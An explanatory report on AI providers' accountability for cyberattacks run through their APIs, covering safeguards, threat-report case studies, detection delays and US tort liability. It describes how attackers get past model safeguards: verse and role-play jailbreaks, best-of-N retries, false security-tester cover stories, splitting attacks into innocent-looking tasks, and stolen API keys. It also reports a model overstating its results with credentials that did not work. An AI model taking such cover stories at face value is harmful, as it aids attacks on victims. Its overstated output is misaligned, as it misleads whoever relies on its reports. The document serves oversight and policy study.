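# Holding AI providers to account for misuse through their APIs, and measuring their safeguards independently

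## What a provider controls when its model is sold through an API

AI providers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run general-purpose models and sell access to them through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. Some customers have used these models to build attack infrastructure (the servers, malware and delivery systems used to run a cyberattack). To hold a provider to account for such misuse, an investigator has to work out what the model contributed, what duties the provider had to others, and whether its safeguards (the measures it takes to prevent or detect misuse) work. Much of this depends on how much of its customers' activity the provider can see, which is partly determined by how they bought access to the model.

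### The path of a request

A provider's model may reach the user through a cloud reseller, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose Bedrock service offers models from several companies. It may also pass through a deployer, a business that builds its own product on the model. If the user is an attacker, the chain ends with a victim. Neumann and Singh argue in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* that each party in such a chain can typically see and control only the components it manages, so nobody sees all of it.

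Suppose a software company sells a coding assistant built on Anthropic's model Claude, which it buys through Bedrock. A user asks the assistant for a server program that sends instructions to software on a few hundred other machines and collects the replies. An IT department might need this program, but so might a criminal who has infected those machines, in which case it is a control server (also called a command-and-control or C2 server).

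The deployer sees the request first. It has the user's account details and can refuse the request. Otherwise, it often adds its own instructions and documents before sending the request on with its API key, the secret code that identifies a paying customer. The request then reaches AWS, which sees the deployer's account, not the user's. AWS can also reject the request. For example, it returns an error if the deployer has switched off data storage and the model requires it. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that run beside the model, then check the request. If it passes, the model may still decline to help, and the classifiers can also block a harmful answer. The answer goes back through the deployer, which can filter it too. Once the user copies the program to a rented server, these companies may see nothing further. The victim has no contract with any of them and sees only the attack.

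That leaves the log of prompts and answers. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in force since June 2026, customers of its most capable models must generally let their prompts and answers be stored for 30 days, whichever platform they use. Anthropic holds the data of customers who buy from it directly. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), Bedrock customers who wanted that model at its launch had to let their prompts and outputs go to Anthropic. Under the later rules in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS itself stores this data for up to 30 days, may have people review whatever the classifiers flag, and does not share the stored data with the model's provider. AWS also makes its customers responsible for their end users' inputs and for the model's outputs. If AWS suspects abuse, it may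 email the account holder with questions, so in the example the deployer gets the email about the control server. AWS may also suspend an account that breaks the terms or fails to reply.

### The safeguards

Terms of use give a provider contractual grounds for cutting a customer off, though an attacker can accept the terms and ignore them. Applicants for OpenAI's less restricted security tools must accept its Cyber Abuse Policy, which forbids compromising an information system. The policy also forbids otherwise legitimate work if the person doing it has malicious intent or lacks authorization.

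Providers check some customers' identities more strictly than others'. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and suspended both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Customers who want weaker safeguards for security work must provide more proof of identity. Anthropic asks individuals for a physical government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and asks organizations for a legal name, address and registration number. OpenAI requires individuals to provide a government ID and, since September 2026, use a hardware-backed passkey, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

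These checks are the first step toward vetted access, in which a provider relaxes its safeguards for people it has examined. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as incident response and malware analysis. Red Team Access is for organizations that test systems by attacking them with permission, and allows up to 75 users per organization. Specialized Access is for testing systems such as power grids and allows up to 25. Anthropic reviews applications for this tier together with the US government. OpenAI has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. After approval for either, an administrator must switch the access on before the model responds differently.

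Both companies restrict what a vetted customer may pass on to others. OpenAI forbids resale and downstream use. Anthropic approves outside services one by one and does not yet accept products that let the deployer's customers prompt the model. Its reasoning, given in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), is that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model. If a tool returns only a suggested patch, its user cannot ask for an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). A deployer can therefore reduce risk through the design of its product, without changing the model.

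Refusal training adjusts the model itself so that it declines harmful requests. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) explains that this training is imperfect because requests come in free-form language and a model does not always respond to the same input in the same way. Users exploit this with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, such as by putting the request into verse or asking the model to play a role. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to refuse a broader range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. An outside tester whose account has not been flagged may therefore be refused less often than a suspected attacker would be.

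Classifiers are separate from the model, so the provider can retrain them without changing the model. When a classifier on Claude Fable 5 detects a possibly harmful request, it stops the model from responding. The request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, and the user receives a notice. An investigator who finds an answer in a log therefore has to check which model wrote it. Safeguards can also affect who a provider lets use a model. Anthropic sells Fable 5 for general use, but at first it offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners.

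Providers also review logs later to look for what these immediate checks miss. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker keeps making small changes to the same request, perhaps hundreds of times, until a version gets through, and the pattern shows only when someone reads the attempts together. By default, no Anthropic employee can read stored conversations. A small set of approved reviewers can open them, for instance after an automated flag, and a tamper-proof log records each access. The process on Bedrock is less clear. Anthropic restricts vetted access there because, it says, Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated flags, but the AWS rules provide for review by AWS.

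Banning accounts is the last control a provider applies. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's team detects suspicious activity, investigates it, identifies the actor where the evidence allows, bans the accounts and uses the findings to strengthen the safeguards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) records that the team did this repeatedly between December 2025 and August 2026. A ban comes after the model has already answered, and the person behind the account can try to open another.

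None of these measures is reliable alone, so providers combine them, an approach known as defense in depth. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection. A provider can also decline to release a model. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported a pause of this kind on November 30, 2026.

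### Dual use and the safety margin

These safeguards are hard to set mostly because of dual use, meaning that attackers and defenders use the same skills. In July 2026 Anthropic published the scheme Fable 5's classifiers use to sort cybersecurity requests into four categories.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Malware; ransomware; control servers; "bulletproof" hosting, which ignores complaints of abuse; evading antivirus software | Block all requests |
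| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems; finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
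| Benign use | Secure coding; debugging; installing patches; analyzing logs; taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

Anthropic places an activity in the prohibited category if it offers attackers far more than it offers defenders. The company concedes that defenders regularly use some of what it prohibits, including evasion of security software. In the high-risk dual-use category, whether a request is legitimate or harmful depends on who is doing the work and under what authorization, and a classifier cannot reliably infer either from a prompt. A request for a command-and-control (C2) server, as in the earlier example, is prohibited, but a user who asks for a tool to manage their company's own machines might receive much the same code, because that request counts as general IT administration, which is benign.

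Two of the boundaries matter especially to an investigator. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but fraud and social engineering without malware fall outside the cyber classifiers, though other classifiers may catch them. A scam email that got through is therefore not in itself evidence that the cyber classifiers failed. The boundary between the two dual-use categories moves over time because it depends on uplift, which is what a model lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. If only one model could find a flaw in July, several may be able to find it by December.

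The categories also do not bind every customer equally. Anthropic's program for vetted users bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks and several other activities in every tier. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include control servers, and Red Team Access explicitly covers the development of offensive tools.

Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. This way, a harmful request that looks somewhat milder than it is still gets blocked. The margin also absorbs minor jailbreaks, because a user who gets slightly past the classifier's cut-off reaches material that Anthropic would have preferred to allow anyway, and is still some distance from a working attack. A tester who reports a bypass therefore has to show whether the answer was harmful or only fell within the margin.

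Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which are known as false positives. After Fable 5's release, SC Media relayed complaints from security researchers, one of whom found that the model would not read a blog post related to security. Another reported that the words "write secure code" set off the safeguards. A provider chooses how broadly its safeguards block requests and can revise that choice. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that changes made in August 2026 cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Judging safeguards only by what they stop would reward providers for blocking nearly everything, because it ignores false positives.

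### What the provider cannot see

Attackers can divide a job into pieces. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that sophisticated misuse may run over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it will miss the pattern. Storing exchanges for longer helps only with traffic the provider receives. If an attacker asks Claude for a program's networking code and a competitor's model for help disguising the program, each company sees only its own part of the job, which may look innocent.

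An attacker with a stolen API key sends requests under an honest customer's name, so identity checks point to the wrong person. Anthropic limits the damage among vetted customers by requiring them to replace their API keys at least every seven days. For other accounts, it relies on spotting abnormal behavior, which again requires stored traffic.

Many businesses do not want their traffic stored. Under zero data retention, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has processed them. Anthropic and OpenAI are both trying to keep this promise while still detecting patterns of misuse. Anthropic announced a design in September 2026 that lets eligible customers keep the logs in their own cloud account, where automated systems scan them and send any flags to the customer. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out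 that the customer then needs staff to handle the alerts. OpenAI's version, described in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), also keeps its employees from accessing the content, but the company receives a limited signal about the type of activity and can act on it. Sending alerts to the customer seems well suited to stolen keys, since the victim wants to know about the theft. It is much less useful when the customer is the attacker, and the provider then depends on having chosen its eligible customers well.

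Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer cannot see how it is used. Rescorla notes that such a user can leave out the classifiers and can retrain the model to undo its refusals, with little loss of ability. The developer also cannot recall a model after publishing it. Rescorla concludes that safeguards on hosted models will at best push well-funded attackers toward open ones, which are slightly less capable and require the attacker to supply the computing power. This seems right, and it limits what one can ask of an API provider. The safeguards are still useful because they restrict misuse of capabilities that the hosted model has and the open ones lack.

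### Four senses of accountability

Because control and knowledge are scattered in this way, it matters what "accountable" means. Neumann and Singh distinguish who contributed to a problem, who should fix it, and who is responsible for redress. Whether anyone broke a duty is a separate question. People use "accountable" for all of these, but a provider can be accountable in one sense and not in another.

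Explaining what happened requires evidence. In the control-server example, the deployer knows who the user is, and AWS keeps the traffic for perhaps 30 days. Anthropic, which built the model, may have neither the user's identity nor the traffic, so it could be unable to explain what happened even if it were willing.

Meeting a duty means doing what a law, a contract or the provider's own published policy requires. A provider can meet every duty and still have its model contribute to an attack, since no safeguard is perfect. It can also neglect a duty, such as running a required test, without anyone being hurt.

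Proof that a model wrote part of a control server does not establish who should pay for the victim's loss, because the user, the deployer and the reseller also played a part.

Being made to change means someone with authority over the provider can force it to alter a safeguard or withdraw a product. This can happen without an attack or a victim. The US order of June 2026, for example, followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, even though its own tests showed that weaker models could find the same flaws.

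## How to reconstruct a misuse case and the model's part in it

To work out what a model contributed to an attack, an investigator first has to establish which accounts sent the requests and over what period, what the users asked for, and what the safeguards blocked and let through. The investigator can then ask how long the provider took to notice, what harm followed, and whether other tools would have served the attacker just as well. The order matters because the investigator has to know when the misuse began to work out how long detection took.

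Most of the information needed to reconstruct a misuse case is in the provider's logs, which outsiders cannot read. Outsiders rely instead on threat reports, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google describe misuse they have found and stopped.

### A Russian espionage campaign

Anthropic's September 2026 threat report includes a long account of a group it calls GTG-20006, which targeted governments, embassies, defense bodies and drone makers, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, a news story for The Record, writes that Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service.

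The group attacked from servers it controlled. In one operation it broke into at least three companies that run guest WiFi for hotels and redirected guests' traffic to its own machines, which offered them malware. It also ran a phishing platform, for which AI workflows researched and registered domains, set up the hosting, sent the emails and watched the control channels for new victims. Other AI agents checked whether security products detected the group's malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until it was no longer detected. The human operators stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that drove these workflows in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

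| Question | What Anthropic states | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Which accounts? | More than one operator, at least one a Russian speaker | Number of accounts; how the group got access (direct purchase, reseller or stolen keys) |
| Over what period? | The whole report covers December 2025 to August 2026 | Dates for this case |
| What did they ask for? | Help at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data | The wording or number of requests; any cover story |
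| What did the safeguards block? | Nothing | Any refusals or classifier blocks |
| What got through? | Commands run on victims' systems, password theft, rebuilt malware | Which steps were Claude's and which another tool's |
| How long did detection take? | Nothing | First misuse, first flag, date of any ban, what raised the alarm |
| What harm followed? | More than 20 organizations targeted; several large thefts | How many of those organizations the group broke into |
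| Would other tools have served? | AI made the group faster | Any comparison with other models |

The entry on what got through is uncertain because Anthropic's case study doesn't always make clear which steps involved Claude. It mostly says that the group "used AI", and names Claude only for certain steps, such as rebuilding detected malware. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic lists the group among those that directed Claude to run commands on victims' networks and take data, so Claude certainly did some of the hands-on work. Some readers have filled the remaining gaps themselves. Martin writes that the spies used Claude to reverse-engineer a drone's vision system, which may well be true but is an inference, since Anthropic says only that they spent several days doing so.

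The harm is also hard to count. The figure of more than 20 organizations covers those that appeared in the group's "operational planning, reconnaissance, and live operations", so it may include some that the group never attacked. The thefts are more definite. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two drone-component makers, took mail records from at least eight organizations, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. For a French-speaking hacktivist in the same report, Anthropic counts targets and break-ins separately, with 42 targets and access to the internal systems of at least 14.

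The lack of information about blocked requests matters most for judging Anthropic, because the safeguards slowed the group down if Claude refused half of its requests but failed if Claude refused none. Anthropic can report refusals when it chooses to. In a case from the Central African Republic, it reported that Claude would not help a Russian propagandist name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The propagandist attributed the story to anonymous sources instead.

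### Earlier cases and other providers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) gives more of the answers. A Chinese state-sponsored group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. The operators got their requests through by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent.

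Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in that campaign. It inferred this from the pace and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second, but it did not define the unit of work. In one of its examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. The human share of that job was between 1 and 14 percent by time but far larger by the importance of the decisions, because people chose the targets, approved the move to exploitation and decided which data to take. The estimate is therefore a much better guide to how much labor the attackers saved than to how far the model was responsible.

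Claude's output also exaggerated its results. It included credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check it. An investigator reading the logs has to do the same, since a claim of a successful break-in in the model's output is not proof that one happened.

People directed the operation much more, and throughout, in the extortion case that Anthropic identified in June 2025 and published that August. The attacker got into victims' networks through compromised VPNs (the services staff use to connect from outside). Anthropic called this style of attack "vibe hacking", in which the operator sets a general goal, such as retrieving data from a list of targets, and lets the model write and run the scripts. The Russian campaign of 2026 mixed the two approaches. People chose each target, but Anthropic also found scheduled jobs that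 renewed stolen access tokens and copied victims' cloud storage with nobody involved.

OpenAI reports less about attacks and more about its safeguards. Its *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a few ChatGPT accounts that Russian-speaking criminals used to work on malware, password theft and control servers. The models refused openly malicious requests, including those for exploits and for a keylogger, which records what a victim types. The users then asked for harmless-looking components and probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI says that its models did not run any of the tools and that it cannot verify what happened off its platform. The report gives no victims, dates or time to detection.

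A later OpenAI report, from October 2026, shows how useful it is to say what a model did not do. It covers a fake research center that Russian operatives used for propaganda in Latin America. Much of what the center published appeared to be original work by local employees who did not know who they were working for, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

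Google can sometimes start from the attacker's code, because its reports also draw on break-ins that its subsidiary Mandiant investigates. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes a script that criminals planned to use to exploit a flaw in a widely used administration tool and get past its two-factor authentication. Google may have found the script before anyone used it. It has high confidence that an AI model helped find and exploit the flaw, because the code had textbook formatting, many explanatory notes and an invented severity score. It does not believe the model was its own, Gemini. An investigator can tell from clues like these that a model took part but not which one, and so does not know which provider to ask for logs.

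PROMPTSPY, Android malware described in the same report, is much easier to trace. It sends a description of the phone's screen to a particular Gemini model and carries out the taps and swipes the model returns, so anyone who analyzes the malware can see which model it depends on. Google also caught APT27, a group linked to China, using Gemini to speed up work on software that probably manages a network of relays for hiding where attacks come from. Google doesn't say how long it took to detect either case.

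### How long detection takes

The delay that matters is the time between the first harmful request and the provider noticing the misuse. Anthropic noticed the Chinese campaign in mid-September 2025, then spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts as it found them. Those ten days cover only its response. Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so readers can't work out the earlier delay from its account. It admits only that the operators' cover story kept them unnoticed for long enough to launch the campaign.

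Anthropic reported how long the misuse lasted in two cases involving stolen API keys. An attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for roughly three weeks, and the French-speaking hacktivist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys, rotating them so that the requests blended in with those of the rightful owners. Anthropic may have noticed some of this misuse before it ended, so detection may have taken less time than these durations suggest.

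Attackers often need much less time than that. In one ShinyHunters case, an attacker went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro describes a case from Google in which a criminal planned, built and ran a mass theft of credentials in under six hours. A provider that reacts within days cannot help those victims, though it can protect later ones. It would therefore be useful to know how many organizations an attacker had reached when the provider stepped in, as well as how many days had passed.

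### Whether other tools would have served

OpenAI found no evidence that its models gave the malware developers abilities they could not have obtained from public resources. Anthropic instead asks whether AI increased an attacker's speed, scale or depth. These tests can give opposite answers about the same case. The developers could presumably have learned to write each component from public documentation, but OpenAI also records that they repeatedly returned to the same code to debug it. Documentation could not have debugged it for them, so the model's help probably counts as uplift by Anthropic's test.

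The answer also depends on who the attacker is. A group tied to a state intelligence service can presumably write its own malware, and Anthropic says that none of the operations in its report depended on an entirely new technique. Claude's main contribution to the Russian campaign was probably speed, especially in rebuilding malware as soon as a security product caught it. Anthropic says only that capable attackers can now outpace defenders "at least in theory". The hacktivist is a clearer case of uplift. One person broke into at least 14 organizations and built a search engine over tens of millions of rows of personal data, so that anyone could look up people affiliated with a political movement by name. One person probably could not have done all that by hand in a few months.

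The model's part in an attack also depends on whether a different model would have sufficed. Attackers can now download ready-made frameworks, such as PentAGI, that coordinate AI agents in an attack. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) offers defenders guidance against attackers who use another such framework, ARTEX. These frameworks make it easier to switch models, but they still need a capable one. Some evidence suggests that attackers prefer some models to others. A Russian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed. Theft of ordinary API keys is weaker evidence of such a preference, because a stolen key also gives the thief free computing power and hides their identity behind the owner's.

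An investigator with the logs could test this by running the same requests through the best open-weight model available at the time and asking a specialist to compare the results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes doing so for these cases. The comparison would not settle whether the model was a legal cause of the harm.

### What threat reports can and cannot establish

A good case study proves that a kind of misuse happened at least once, and it may show how. It is a poor guide to how common that misuse is, because the provider picks the cases. Anthropic says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel ones. Its statement that AI directly carried out or orchestrated a majority of the operations therefore applies only to the ones it selected. That statement and Google Threat Intelligence Group's finding that malicious users, like everyone else,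 most commonly used language models for research and troubleshooting can both be true.

Martin points out that Anthropic's September report has no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic did publish a partial figure of 832 accounts banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber misuse. It says it found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3 percent of these accounts, or about 560, used AI to write malware. But one person may hold several accounts, and nobody knows how many accounts Anthropic missed.

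Outside evidence can confirm parts of a case. Microsoft published its own report on the hotel WiFi attacks in July 2026, two months before Anthropic's, and linked the attacks to a branch of Midnight Blizzard. Microsoft's report is good evidence for the attacks and the attribution, but only someone with the logs can check what Claude did. Anthropic also does not say whether it found the group before or after Microsoft published, so readers cannot tell whether its own monitoring caught the group. In the Central African case, Anthropic does say how it found the account, which was through a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

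Shared identifiers are the best link between an account and an attack. OpenAI (2025) found that someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages, in a case that resembled activity described by the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) on Korean-language accounts reports a looser match between technical traces OpenAI found and those the security firm Trellix had tied to attacks on South Korean diplomatic missions.

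Providers can make this kind of checking easier by publishing indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers, which defenders can look for in their own records. Anthropic's report on the Chinese campaign contained none, and people doubted it, as the headline of *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* shows. The September 2026 report includes indicators but keeps the victims anonymous, so an outsider cannot ask them what happened.

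### Does a provider look worse for publishing more?

David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, argues that companies will stop sharing misuse cases unless somebody rewards them for it or makes them do it. Martin quotes his warning that some coverage would report what Claude "was used to" do without mentioning that the public knows only because Anthropic investigated and stopped it.

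Coverage of the September report only partly supports this. *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (Constantin, 2026) puts the misuse in its headline but opens with Anthropic detecting and stopping it. Reuters' headline, *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, credits the company. Martin's headline describes Anthropic catching spies, and Martin reports that security experts largely applauded the report. A few headlines are a small sample, but they do not suggest that candor ruined the company's reputation.

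Publishing can also be good for business, because a frightening case study can advertise the model. Anthropic ended its 2025 report on the Chinese campaign by urging security teams to try AI for defense, and it presented Claude's abilities as crucial for that work.

Agranovich's worry applies much more strongly to counting cases. Suppose two providers each have 1,000 accounts misusing their models. One finds 800 and publishes the number, while the other finds 100 and publishes nothing. Anyone who ranks them by published cases will put the better one last. The content of a report can mislead in the same way. OpenAI lists its models' refusals and Anthropic mostly does not, so a reader might conclude that OpenAI's safeguards work better, when the companies may only have written up their cases differently. An outsider should treat a provider's silence as missing data and compare providers only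 on facts that all of them have disclosed.

### The minimum a misuse report should contain

For an outsider to judge a provider's conduct, and not just the attacker's, a report on a serious case would need at least the following:

1. How many accounts the attacker used, how each got access (directly, through a reseller or deployer, or with a stolen key), and whether the provider had banned the same people before.
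2. The dates of the first harmful request, the first automated flag, the first human review, the last ban and any warning to victims.
3. Which models answered, and which safeguards the provider applied to those accounts.
4. What the attacker asked for, sorted by the provider's own published categories, with the number of requests blocked and answered in each.
5. How the attacker got past the safeguards, in general terms, and what alerted the provider.
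6. How many organizations the attacker planned to attack, tried to attack and broke into, and whether each figure comes from the logs, the victims or the attacker's own claims.
7. What the attacker could probably have done without this model, and how the provider tested that.
8. What the provider changed afterward, how many similar cases it found in the same period, and why it chose to publish this one.

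A report on the user who asked a coding assistant for a control server might state, with invented numbers, that one account sent 40 requests from March 2 onward. Classifiers blocked 25 of them as prohibited and allowed the other 15 as ordinary IT administration. The first flag came on March 3, and a reviewer opened it on March 20. These details show that the classifiers flagged the account within a day, but the provider took another 17 days to look at the flag. If the provider had written only that a sophisticated attacker evaded its safeguards, readers would have blamed the classifiers instead of the delay in review.

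Providers have reasons to withhold some of this. An exact account of what triggered detection would help the next attacker, and victims may not want to be identified. Dates and counts reveal little that would help attackers or identify victims, and a provider could show the more sensitive details to a regulator or an outside reviewer in confidence.

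## Who is liable under existing law

Suppose a customer with an ordinary API account asks a provider's model for a control server and for malware that encrypts files. The provider's classifiers block some requests and miss others. The customer uses the results to lock a hospital's billing and scheduling systems, and the hospital loses $20 million in canceled procedures and repairs. No patient is hurt. The customer owes the hospital compensation and has committed several crimes, but people who attack hospitals are hard to find and often can't pay, so the hospital's lawyers will ask whether the hospital can recover the money from the provider.

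In the United States they would rely mainly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules about when one party must compensate another for harm. These rules differ from state to state, and the hospital would have no close precedent to cite.

### Negligence

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers because it is flexible enough for models that do many kinds of work and accounts better than the alternatives for the benefits that a risky activity brings to other people. To win, the hospital must prove that the provider owed it a duty of care and breached that duty by acting unreasonably, and that the breach caused the loss.

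Duty is probably the weakest part of the hospital's case. Anyone who creates a risk of physical injury generally has to take reasonable care, but courts hesitate to make a company protect strangers from someone else's crime. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers owed people shot by criminals no duty of care in marketing and distributing handguns. The court thought the connection between the makers and the shootings was too remote. An API provider is closer to the attacker than a gun maker is, because it deals directly with the account holder and can cut off the account.

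OpenAI is contesting this point in lawsuits over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in April 2025. AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026) summarizes a complaint by the widow of one victim, who argues that ChatGPT should have had guardrails to alert others when a user seemed to be planning imminent harm. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that the company has also asked the court to dismiss three of the suits, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information. These motions appear to still be pending.

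The hospital has a better answer to the argument about factual information, since working malware is a tool and many providers' own policies prohibit it. But unlike the widow, who is suing over a death, the hospital lost money, and US courts usually refuse to compensate purely financial losses in negligence cases. In 2019, the California Supreme Court ruled against businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles but suffered no injury or property damage. The hospital's lawyers would therefore look for damaged property, such as machines that the malware ruined. It is less clear whether encrypted files count as damaged property.

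Ramakrishnan wants courts to relax this limit when a model causes economic or emotional injury by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. That fits a model that breaks into a network by itself better than the hospital's case, where a person carried out the attack. The hospital could reply that a human programmer who knowingly wrote malware for a criminal would be a wrongdoer too. That argument would be more convincing if the customer had openly asked for ransomware than if they had asked for a tool to manage office computers.

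#### Breach and the Hand formula

A provider breaches its duty if it fails to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. Judge Learned Hand expressed this standard as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor. Under his formula, the owner is negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. If a precaution only reduces the probability of harm, P is the size of that reduction.

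Suppose the provider could have upgraded its filter for $2 million a year, and the upgrade would have cut the yearly chance of an attack from 2 percent to 1 percent. Such an attack would cost its victims $500 million in total, including the hospital's $20 million. For $2 million a year, the provider could have reduced the expected yearly loss from $10 million to $5 million, so its failure to do so looks unreasonable.

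The result depends on what counts as a burden. A stricter filter blocks more harmless requests, which burdens the provider's other customers. If the upgrade blocked a million more harmless requests a year and each block cost the user $4 in lost time, the total burden would rise to $6 million, and the provider would have been right not to upgrade.

The probabilities are also much less certain than they look. The $2 million upgrade is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of attack by at least 0.4 percentage points, and expert witnesses could easily disagree about whether it does. Some attackers the new filter stopped would switch to an open-weight model. If half of those it stopped did so and succeeded, the saving would fall to $2.5 million. The formula also treats a dollar the hospital loses as equal to a dollar the provider saves.

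Juries rarely see the formula, and a judge usually tells them to decide what a reasonably careful company would have done. They may consider what other providers do and whether the company met its regulatory duties. The hospital might therefore do better to focus on a simpler failure than the choice of filter. If a classifier flagged the account within a day and nobody looked at the flag for 17 days, as in the invented log in the previous section, a jury could see that something went wrong without any estimate of rare disasters.

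Ramakrishnan would go further and let the hospital's case reach a jury without separate evidence of carelessness in some cases, such as when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or clearly falls short of what people can legitimately expect. Courts already allow something similar in product liability cases involving malfunctions. This would help the hospital greatly, because a victim cannot easily learn how a provider trained and tested its model.

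#### Causation and the attacker's crime

Even if the formula shows that the provider was careless not to buy the filter, the provider might not have to pay the hospital. The hospital has to show that this carelessness more likely than not caused its loss. In the example, the filter would have halved the chance of an attack. On those figures alone, the probability that it would have prevented this one is exactly 50 percent, and the hospital has to show more than 50 percent.

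The hospital therefore needs evidence about its own attack. In a lawsuit, it can demand the provider's logs through discovery, the pretrial exchange of evidence, and have an expert run the attacker's requests through the better filter. If a provider or reseller deletes its logs after 30 days, the hospital has to identify the model and send a demand to preserve the evidence within that time.

The provider will also argue that the attacker would have obtained the same malware elsewhere, so the comparison with other tools matters legally. If an open-weight model could have written the control server just as well, the hospital would probably have suffered the same attack without the provider's carelessness. But if the model mainly sped up the attacker's work, the hospital can argue that a slower attack would have given its staff time to stop it.

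The attacker's crime could also be a superseding cause, meaning a later act by someone else that relieves an earlier careless party of liability. Courts generally don't treat a crime this way if the risk of that crime was what made the earlier conduct careless. A hotel that leaves a guest's door with a broken lock, for instance, can't escape liability by blaming the burglar. Providers install cyber classifiers to stop criminals, so a provider would struggle to argue that criminal use was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that too much happened between its conduct and the harm, because the attacker also had to rent a server, get into the hospital's network and avoid its defenses.

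If the hospital wins, the court has to divide the $20 million in damages. Suppose a jury assigns 70 percent of the fault to the attacker, 20 percent to the provider and 10 percent to the hospital, which had left a known flaw unpatched. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the provider owes $4 million. In a state with full joint and several liability, under which one defendant may have to cover what another can't pay, it owes $18 million.

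### Product liability

The hospital could instead claim that the model was a defective product. US courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, have disagreed about software, and have been reluctant to apply it to information. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two people who became seriously ill after relying on a guidebook to wild mushrooms, holding that the ideas in a book are not a product. A provider will compare its model's answers to the book, and may add that an API is a service because the customer never receives the model.

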